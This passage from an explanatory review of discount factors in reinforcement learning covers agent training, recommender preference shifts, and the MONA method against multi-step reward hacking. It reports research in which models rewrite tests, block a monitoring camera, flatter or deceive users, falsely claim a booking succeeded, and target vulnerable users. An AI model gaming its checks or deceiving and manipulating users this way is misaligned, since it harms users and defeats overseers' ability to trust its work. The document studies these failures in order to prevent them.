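The two results fit together once we ask what the extra turns buy. Suppose a short approach succeeds with probability p and a longer one, which takes k more turns, succeeds with probability q. If the only reward comes at the end, the longer approach has the higher return when

γ > (p/q)^(1/k)

This is the earlier threshold for waiting, with chances of success instead of reward sizes. In the guessing game both strategies always succeed, so the threshold is 1 and an agent with any lower γ chooses the faster strategy, as the designer wants. If ten extra turns raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%, the threshold is about 0.972. An agent with γ = 0.95 then chooses the faster strategy, losing a quarter of its successes to save ten turns.

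That explanation is not quite complete for AppWorld. Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often agents trained with ordinary GRPO solved them. The next table gives average turns and success rates for the 9-billion-parameter model, including results for a version of ProCredit that applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.95 only if all attempts succeed |
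|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 turns, 95.2% | 14.0 turns, 88.6% | 15.7 turns, 93.2% |
| Medium | 21.5 turns, 78.7% | 18.0 turns, 64.8% | 20.1 turns, 71.1% |
| Hard | 31.2 turns, 19.4% | 24.1 turns, 9.8% | 28.1 turns, 15.4% |

On hard tasks, the discounted agent used seven fewer turns on average and succeeded half as often. Putting those averages into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.91, so the longer approach was worth more even at γ = 0.95. This calculation is rough, because the averages include failed attempts and the formula leaves out the progress rewards. But it suggests that maximising discounted return on hard tasks was not the reason the agent cut turns there.

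A more likely cause is a general tendency toward brevity that the model learned elsewhere. When all the attempts in a group succeed, they differ only in their route, and at γ = 0.95 the shortest one had the highest average credit in 92–94% of such groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, this was true in only 5–16% of groups. The last column of the table supports this explanation. Discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded still lowered success on medium and hard tasks, except for the smallest model.

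A discount factor (γ) below 1 suits a set of tasks that take similar numbers of turns, if slower approaches to them are no more reliable than faster ones. It is risky when one model has to learn both short and long tasks, as most general-purpose agents do.

The choice of γ can also matter little when attempts are short. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve maths problems by writing and running code, with at most three turns per problem. Of the four values of γ they tested, 0.9 gave the best average score, 46.9%, compared with 46.2% at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the first of three turns still gets 81% of the final reward.

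Even this small advantage may not come from γ. The scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without the method's extra reward for partly correct code, so the comparison seems to change both γ and the extra reward. When Ding and colleagues added discounting without the extra reward, the average fell from 46.2% to 45.3%.

### Shortening the reasoning before an answer

Length also matters within a single response, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer, which takes time and money. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ to the power of the number of reasoning tokens. It uses GRPO, with one discounted reward for each complete response.

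Maximizing discounted reward still maximizes accuracy if γ is above the Blackwell discount factor. That factor can be very close to 1 when responses differ in length by hundreds of tokens. For example, if a model could reach 90% accuracy with 500 tokens or 88% with 300, the formula above gives a threshold of about 0.9999.

In practice, nobody knows the threshold in advance. The researchers lowered γ until training accuracy began to suffer, and then kept the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run. The results on two sets of maths problems were as follows:

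| Model and test | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |

Responses became 13–22% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers chose γ to preserve accuracy in training, so this shows that a good setting exists and carries over to new problems. It does not show that discounting is safe in general. When they tried a range of values on another model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

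Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. The researchers also penalised large changes to the policy, because a model that shortens its responses too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

Designers can control length more directly. Yang and colleagues describe methods that give no reward to responses above a fixed limit, and others that penalize only the excess. For agents, Liu and colleagues note that designers who use GRPO often adjust the maximum number of turns instead. Such a limit doesn't affect attempts that stay below it, whereas γ penalizes every turn. But a single limit for all tasks can cut off the ones that need more turns.

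### Discounting and shortcuts that cheat

Some short routes to a reward are reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Yang and colleagues recount the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for collecting items, so it circled a small area to collect the same ones repeatedly and never finished the race. A coding agent could similarly rewrite a failing test so that it passes, without fixing the bug.

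Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find such a shortcut. An agent with a 1% chance of finding one on each turn would find at least one shortcut in about 10% of 10-turn attempts and 33% of 40-turn attempts. Real agents may not follow this pattern, because the chance may change during a task and an agent that finds a shortcut may not take it.

Lowering γ favours short attempts, which gives quick cheating an advantage over slow, honest work. Suppose an agent can cheat by rewriting the test in 3 turns or fix the bug in 30, and the checker passes both. At γ = 1, the first turn gets the same credit either way. At γ = 0.95, it gets 0.90 for cheating and 0.23 for the repair, so training gives cheating about four times as much credit. Discounting also reduces the credit for exploits that take many turns to set up, but it reduces the credit for honest work of the same length equally.

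Yang and colleagues warn that each extra term in a reward, such as one for partial progress, gives the policy something new to exploit, and that a single reward at the end is harder to hack. ProCredit limits this danger by rewarding changes in the agent's progress, so an agent that passes a check, undoes its work and passes the check again gets credit only once.

This protection depends on γ being 1. Suppose an agent passes a check and breaks it ten turns later. The gain and the loss cancel at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.95 the loss counts for only 60% of the gain, so the turn that passed the check keeps 40% of its credit even though the check now fails.

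## Learners whose environment is people

Recommenders and chatbots can change what people want, what they believe and what they are used to. These changes are harder to undo than a coding agent's changes to files, which a designer can usually restore. Pandora's adverts weakened a listening habit, and too many HeartSteps suggestions made people less responsive. Those changes lowered later rewards, so a longer horizon protected the user. But a change in a person can also raise later rewards, in which case a longer horizon gives the learner an incentive to cause it.

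An induced preference shift is a change in people's preferences caused by a system's own choices. A system that maximises clicks or viewing time is neither rewarded nor penalised for the shift itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

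### Why an easily satisfied user is worth more

Suppose a news app can show a reader balanced articles or sensational ones. At first the reader clicks on 60% of the balanced articles and 50% of the sensational ones. After ten sessions of sensational articles, the reader has come to prefer them and from then on clicks on 80%. With one article per session, the app loses 0.1 clicks a session for ten sessions and then gains 0.2 a session indefinitely. Shifting the reader's taste has the higher return when

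0.2 · γ¹⁰ > 0.1 · (1 − γ¹⁰)

which means γ > 0.896. A learner with γ = 0.85 leaves the reader alone, and one with γ = 0.95 spends ten sessions changing them. Whether the reader is better off afterwards has no effect on the calculation.

Some tastes bring in more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues mention that a platform may have more content for one taste than another, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which people's political views became more polarised when they saw opposing ones. A simple Q-learning recommender learned to exploit this effect to shift its users' preferences.

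If the reader in the news example clicked on 62% of sensational articles from the start, and the other numbers stayed the same, a learner with γ = 0 would show those articles because they get more clicks today. The reader's taste would shift just as before, even though the incentive to change it is hidden.

### Tastes that follow the recommendations

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a contextual bandit that learns a user's tastes as if they were fixed, although each recommendation pulls them a little towards the item shown. The pull weakens over time, since early experiences tend to shape people's preferences most.

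A version with two items shows how this works. Let comedy be at +1 and drama at −1, and let y be the user's taste, somewhere between them. The recommender estimates y from the user's ratings and shows comedy with probability

e^(ay) / (e^(ay) + e^(−ay))

The number a measures how strongly the recommender favours the item it expects the user to like. At a = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high a it shows only the expected favourite. The user's taste, y, stops changing on average when it equals the mean of the items shown, which gives y = tanh(ay). The table shows where a user who starts with a slight preference for comedy ends up.

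| a | Final taste (y) | Share of recommendations that are comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |

Up to a = 1, every user ends up in the middle, whatever they liked at first. Above 1, a slight preference grows into a strong one, and a user who started with a slight preference for drama ends up equally far on the other side. (Lankireddy and colleagues state that all the resting points in their model are stable. In this example the middle one isn't when a is above 1, because any small preference moves the user away from it.)

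The paper's own example has three items and two dimensions of taste. Three users with different starting tastes ended up with the same tastes at a = 7, but with different tastes at a = 8. How fast tastes changed relative to learning had little effect on the final tastes.

The bandit's estimate also ends up matching the user's taste, even though its assumption that tastes are fixed is false. A designer who checks only the accuracy of its predictions would therefore find nothing wrong. These results come from a mathematical model, and real tastes may not follow recommendations so closely, but the model does not need a learner that looks ahead to produce them.

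### A myopic and a far-sighted recommender compared

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 on the same simulated users. Each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites.

The users start with tastes near 130°. At each step they shift towards tastes that would suit what they expect to see next, and they expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. Users with tastes near 270° choose most consistently, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Consistency has a second, weaker peak at 80°.

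The far-sighted recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly. With random recommendations, users' tastes drifted towards the other peak instead.

Carroll and colleagues measured this by scoring the items each user chose against three sets of tastes: the user's actual tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two columns of the table are for recommenders trained with a penalty, described below.

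| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic with penalty | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But judged by their initial tastes, its users would have found the same items worthless. The myopic recommender scored higher on that measure, but its 1.99 is still far below 5.71, so it had also changed its users considerably.

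Carroll and colleagues chose these users so that a far-sighted learner would earn more reward by shifting their preferences. The experiment shows what such a learner does when it has that incentive, but not how often the incentive arises with real users.

### Predicting the shift before deployment

Researchers can look up each user's taste in a simulation, but a real platform has only logs of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on only those two kinds of data, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten recommendations each, and kept another 2,500 histories to check its predictions.

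The network predicts a user's next taste from their history. A fixed rule then turns the predicted taste into a probability for each item on offer, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the logs. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick some items, then they simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. They can then forecast how users' tastes would change under the new recommender without trying it on real people.

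The network predicted the next taste almost as accurately as a calculation that used the true rules. Its forecasts for whole recommenders were less reliable. A far-sighted recommender trained inside the learned model without a penalty had a forecast total score of 7.17 on the three measures, but its true score was 3.36. For the recommender with the penalty, the forecast was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The forecasts ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much less harmful than it was.

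The method also depends on knowing how tastes lead to choices. If the fixed rule for this is wrong, the network will infer the wrong tastes. Different tastes can also produce the same choices. A mistaken rule tended to predict choices less well, which gives designers one way to notice it.

### What a penalty on influence costs

The penalty uses the same scores. Let E be the user's engagement with an item, E₀ the engagement they would have had with their initial tastes, and Eᵣ the engagement they would have had with the tastes that random recommendations produce. The designer subtracts a multiple ν of each gap:

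reward = E − ν(E − E₀) − ν(E − Eᵣ)

Carroll and colleagues give E, E₀ and Eᵣ equal weight (ν = 1/3). The recommender then receives little reward for an item that appeals to a user only because the recommender has changed that user's preferences.

With this penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it leaves the recommender with less engagement than the plain myopic one, so a company that chose far-sighted training for the extra engagement would lose that benefit.

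The penalised myopic recommender scored higher than the unpenalised one on every measure, including engagement. This result might not have held with other simulated users, because a learner with γ = 0 can't plan to keep later tastes near the baselines, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a recommender, because it writes what they read. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models produced the ratings, and training made well-rated conversations more likely.

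| Situation | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | 1 | Encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

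The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

None of this required a long horizon. In the one-turn situations, γ has no effect because there is no later reward to discount. In the booking example, the false claim gets an immediate thumbs-up from a user who can't see the error. The model influences the user and gets its reward in the same step, as happened with the bank whose predictions changed its borrowers' default rates.

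Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. The training was unstable, and the models became no more harmful than with one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but their experiments don't test that prediction.

The first version of the therapy chats unrealistically assumed that every user would reward encouragement. In a second version, most users rewarded good advice and only a small, vulnerable group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background information and encouraged only them. This policy earns the most reward because each kind of user gets the reply they rate highly. It is also hard to detect, since at 2% the trained model scored no differently from the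 original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

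All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the reactions are unrealistic. In the smoking example, users who take the risk have a good time and then rate the chatbot more highly. The 2% finding makes this matter less, because a few users who react this way would be enough for the chatbot to learn the behavior. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

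### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A related problem appeared in a deployed chatbot after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

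OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the longer account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have worsened the problem in some cases.

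OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither account describes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the release had measured similar short-term reactions. Users in a small A/B test appeared to like the new version, and the company's other evaluations of its behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. In the Pandora experiment, a short test would have missed most of the harm because listeners took a year to respond. The problem with OpenAI's update was plain within two days of the full release, so a better measure would probably have helped more than a longer test.

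Raising γ would not obviously have helped either. If a user enjoys flattery every time, the incentive to flatter is even stronger for a learner that adds up a year of thumbs-up ratings.

### Keeping the learner myopic

One response is to keep γ at 0 for systems that influence people, so that training gives the systems no credit for making people easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues attribute this proposal to Krueger and colleagues and to Farquhar and colleagues. The recommender simulation provides some support for it, since the myopic learner shifted its users much less than the far-sighted one did.

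The main objection to myopic learning is that it can still change people. The bandit with two items pushed users to extremes without looking ahead, and the chatbots learned to mislead people within a single turn. A low γ is most useful against influence that lowers reward now and raises it later, such as the ten sessions of sensational news, but it does nothing to discourage flattery that earns reward immediately.

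A myopic learner also gives up benefits that people would want. A language tutor has to teach dull grammar before its students can enjoy a novel. In live tests, YouTube and Spotify found gains from counting later engagement.

### Penalising influence without a neutral baseline

A designer who wants those benefits can train a far-sighted learner and penalise it for influencing people. The objection is that any such penalty needs a baseline for what the person would have wanted without the system, and no choice of baseline is neutral.

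Initial tastes are the simplest choice, but people change their minds for good reasons. A penalty based on someone's first week with a music app discourages the app from helping them to like jazz. The table contains a sign of this. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender chose items that suited users' initial tastes (a score of 6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

An earlier recommender may also have shaped users' initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues try to get round this by training a second network to infer from later choices what users liked when they first arrived. Even a perfect estimate would only recover users' tastes just before the platform's first recommendation, and other media, advertising and friends would already have influenced those tastes for years.

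Carroll and colleagues offer random recommendations, which don't tie people to their past tastes, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Ideally, they would know how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and consider all the available content, but nobody can collect such data. Random recommendations can also change tastes. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, a recommender that picks at random (a = 0) draws every user towards the average of the catalogue, whatever they liked before, so the "natural" shift would be towards celebrity gossip if that made up most of the catalogue.

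A large gap from a baseline is better evidence that a recommender should be investigated than that it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues present their measures in roughly this way, treating the baselines as a cautious list of changes that are probably safe and accepting that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes. Combining two baselines makes the result depend less on the faults of either, but someone still has to decide which changes belong on the list.

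### Rewarding later judgements

The other option is to change what the reward measures. The designer can ask someone a week or a year later whether a reply helped, instead of asking whether they liked it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure this.

The argument for waiting is that people often learn something in the meantime. The user with the imaginary ticket learns at the airport, if not before, that it doesn't exist, so a rating given after the trip would punish the false claim that an immediate rating rewarded. Someone whose chatbot encouraged them to start smoking may come to regret it. Counting more clicks can't reveal this regret. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a 2024 model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a platform that treats engagement as a measure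 of benefit to its users benefits them very little.

Later judgements are slow and scarce, and a single answer about the past year has to cover hundreds of conversations. More seriously, the system may have changed the person judging it. After a year with a chatbot that agrees with their politics, a user may hold more extreme views and sincerely praise the chatbot for its honesty. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may rate it highly for that reason. Waiting gives users time to check a false claim, but it doesn't help them detect an influence that has also changed their standards.

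A designer could instead ask people in advance what they want from the system and judge the results against that. This protects someone who says they want to stop gambling and later uses a chatbot that encourages them to bet. But it also gives priority to people's earlier wishes, so someone who has changed their mind for good reasons would have to persuade the designer that the new view is their own.

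## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An overseer can score an action when the agent takes it, by forecasting how useful it will be later, instead of waiting to ask people how it turned out. The agent then maximises only the present step's reward, which includes this forecast. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind at Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step, even when the overseer wouldn't recognise the hack.

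### Two ways to count the future

An ordinary learner picks the action that maximises

present reward + γ · (expected return from the next state)

A MONA learner picks the action that maximises

present reward + approval reward

The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Both objectives take account of the future. An ordinary learner estimates it from the rewards that followed similar actions, whereas a MONA learner relies on the overseer, who gives the estimate before seeing the outcome. (The HeartSteps charge for each suggestion entered the reward in the same way.)

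For example, a fishing fleet with γ = 0 catches all 100 tonnes in the pond at once. Suppose an overseer knows that each tonne left in the water becomes 1.05 tonnes, and discounts later catches by a factor of 0.99. The overseer gives an approval reward of 1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04 for each of the first 100 tonnes that the fleet leaves. A tonne caught now earns only 1, so the fleet waits, then catches 5 tonnes in every period, even though it still has γ = 0. If the overseer wrongly believed that the fish don't breed, the approval reward would be 0.99 per tonne and the fleet would empty the pond.

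If the approval reward always equals the discounted value of the best continuation, the MONA objective is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the learner finds the best policy. No real overseer can forecast that well, but Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result for an overseer who knows only the value of following their own policy. The learner then does at least as well as the overseer from every state, measured by the original reward. It can do better because it looks for the best action at each step instead of copying the overseer.

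### What the learner has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a definition of incentives based on causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward the agent is maximising. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects all the later states and rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them.

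They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, namely the present reward and approval. Later rewards don't count towards the present action, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them. An ordinary coding agent might learn to disable a checker early in a task so that its later work passes. A MONA agent would learn this only if disabling the checker earned a high reward on that same step, for instance because the overseer approved of it.

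When the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem also covers only what the objective rewards. A model may have learned other goals before this training began, and an outer loop that selects among whole models by their long-term results could restore the incentive that MONA removes.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten test cases and then a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the second step was the fraction of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of this reward.

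Suppose that the best program the model can write would pass seven out of ten varied tests, or all ten copies of a trivial test. Both sets of tests are correct, so they get the same score. Without the length penalty, the rewards are:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
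| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit. The score for the tests acts as the approval reward, since tests are useful only if they lead to a good program.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training ten times, with the same rewards at each step. Ordinary training earned more measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests that the model hadn't written. In one example, from about 500 steps into training, the task was to write a program that sorts a list. The ordinary model repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary model's programs returned a constant.

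The MONA model still had some reason to write easy tests, because they are more likely to be correct, but this incentive seems to have been weak in these runs. When the problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters, although some of its expected answers were wrong.

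The prompts told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack, but MONA training taught the model nothing new. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA avoids this hack than that it teaches programming well.

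Both kinds of training scored the two steps separately, so separate scores didn't prevent the hack. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found something similar in a text-based gridworld where an agent could take a forbidden shortcut whenever its supervisor was absent. Models learned to take the shortcut whether they were trained with GRPO or with GiGPO, which also gives credit to individual steps. Çağatan and Zhao think the models never tried the safe route, so there was no safe behavior for more precise credit to reinforce. They didn't test MONA, whose overseer could at least have rewarded the first steps along the safe route if a model happened to take them.

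### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push the first one in too.

The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A second box is therefore worth up to 100 extra steps. An episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will score twice if there is time.

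Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer who wants only one box in the hole. They calculated the value of each state for an agent that behaves as intended, and used these values as the approval reward. They then added random noise to represent a worse forecaster, and varied the number of steps over which the agent maximised its reward.

When approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, and longer horizons made double-scoring more common. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid double-scoring. A designer who couldn't recognise double-scoring would struggle to find those horizons by trial and error, because the agent's measured reward is higher when it double-scores.

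The safe range also depends on how complicated the hack is. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it could look further ahead without learning the hack. Without any approval reward, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

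A short-sighted agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the hack and took about as long to learn the intended behaviour as one that started from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

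In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training also led to reward hacking and MONA did not. In another task, a series of auctions, ordinary training never converged on the hack that Farquhar and colleagues expected, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### Looking a few steps ahead

The horizons in Camera Dropbox are examples of M-step myopia, in which the learner counts M rewards and relies on the overseer for everything after that:

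r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1) · r_(M−1) + approval reward for the last of these actions

This is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary training when M covers the whole task. M sets a sharp cut-off, like the battery operator's planning window, so with M = 10 the sum excludes a reward 20 steps away.

Distant rewards can still influence the agent's actions indirectly when M is greater than 1. If M is 10, the agent chooses its first action by counting the rewards for steps 1 to 10, but it chooses its action at step 10 by counting the rewards for steps 10 to 19. The reward at step 19 can therefore change what the agent does at step 10, which can change which first action is best. Farquhar and colleagues find this influence hard to predict but expect it to be milder than in ordinary training.

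An agent with a larger M doesn't always earn more reward. In the paper's three-step example, an agent with M = 1 earns 91 and one with M = 2 earns −91, much like the earlier fork where an intermediate γ led to the wrong branch. An agent can also accidentally carry out a hack that takes more than M steps, if setting it up earns reward within M steps.

The designer also has to choose what counts as a step. If a coding agent's step is a single edit, an overseer can probably judge it. If the step is a day's work, a whole reward hack may fit inside it, in which case MONA does not protect against it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

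### A similar formula for faster learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also combine a shorter horizon with an outside estimate of the future, but they do it to make learning faster. Their estimate is a heuristic, h, which guesses the value of each state from expert knowledge or earlier data. The learner gets the reward

r + (1 − λ)γ · h(next state)

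and trains with a discount factor of λγ. With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, it is a contextual bandit whose reward is the present reward plus a forecast, as in MONA. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 2, and the heuristic supplies some of the missing information about later rewards.

Because the heuristic may be wrong, Cheng and colleagues raise λ as data accumulate, until the learner maximises the original return. MONA keeps the approval reward throughout training. If the agent's own experience gradually replaced the overseer's approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent would learn that a second box earns more reward.

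A heuristic can be useful even if its values are far too low. Cheng and colleagues tested two heuristics on a row of ten positions, one from the values of a random policy and one from those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting position, but its values rose and fell in the same pattern as the true values. The learner found the best policy at a λ of 0.5 or less when it used the random policy's values, but failed at λ = 0.5 when it used the short-sighted policy's values. The same reasoning applies to approval rewards, because an overseer's errors do no harm unless they change which action gets the highest approval.

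### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could make better forecasts by watching what happens next, but doing so can undo the protection. Suppose in the coding task, the overseer gives the tests to a fixed copy of the model, lets it write a program, and uses the program's score as the approval reward. Trivial tests now earn 1.0 and varied ones 0.7. A learner with γ = 0 prefers the trivial tests, because the overseer has moved the reward for the second step into the first.

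When Farquhar and colleagues tried approval from a fixed copy of a model, multi-step hacking returned. The agent learned to influence what the copy did, even though it couldn't coordinate with its own later actions. The next table lists their options for setting the approval reward, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval reward | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
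| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can't learn plans whose value the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
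| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses its later rewards | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval conflicts with asking users later whether a chatbot's reply helped them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Liang and colleagues that tries to reduce flattery by showing overseers a simulated outcome of each reply. Overseers who see the outcome can spot a reply that only sounded helpful, but their approval then also rewards the chatbot for influencing what they will see. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods against flattery.

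### Learning the approval reward from data

The overseer in Camera Dropbox had an exact formula for good behaviour, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the formula with approval learned from examples. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval reward was the difference between their predictions.

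| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the original team released, so they confirm what its published runs contain but don't independently repeat the neural-network training. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which uses a table of values instead of a network. The third row is new and shows an agent that usually failed at the task. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to put in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

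The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath thinks longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back. The second classifier also needs examples of the hack. An overseer wouldn't have examples of a hack that nobody had recognised, and MONA is meant for such hacks.

### What MONA costs and what it misses

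MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. A chatbot that flatters its user, or falsely claims to have booked a ticket, gets its reward immediately. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before scoring it, but the explanation would give the agent another chance to mislead the overseer within the same step.

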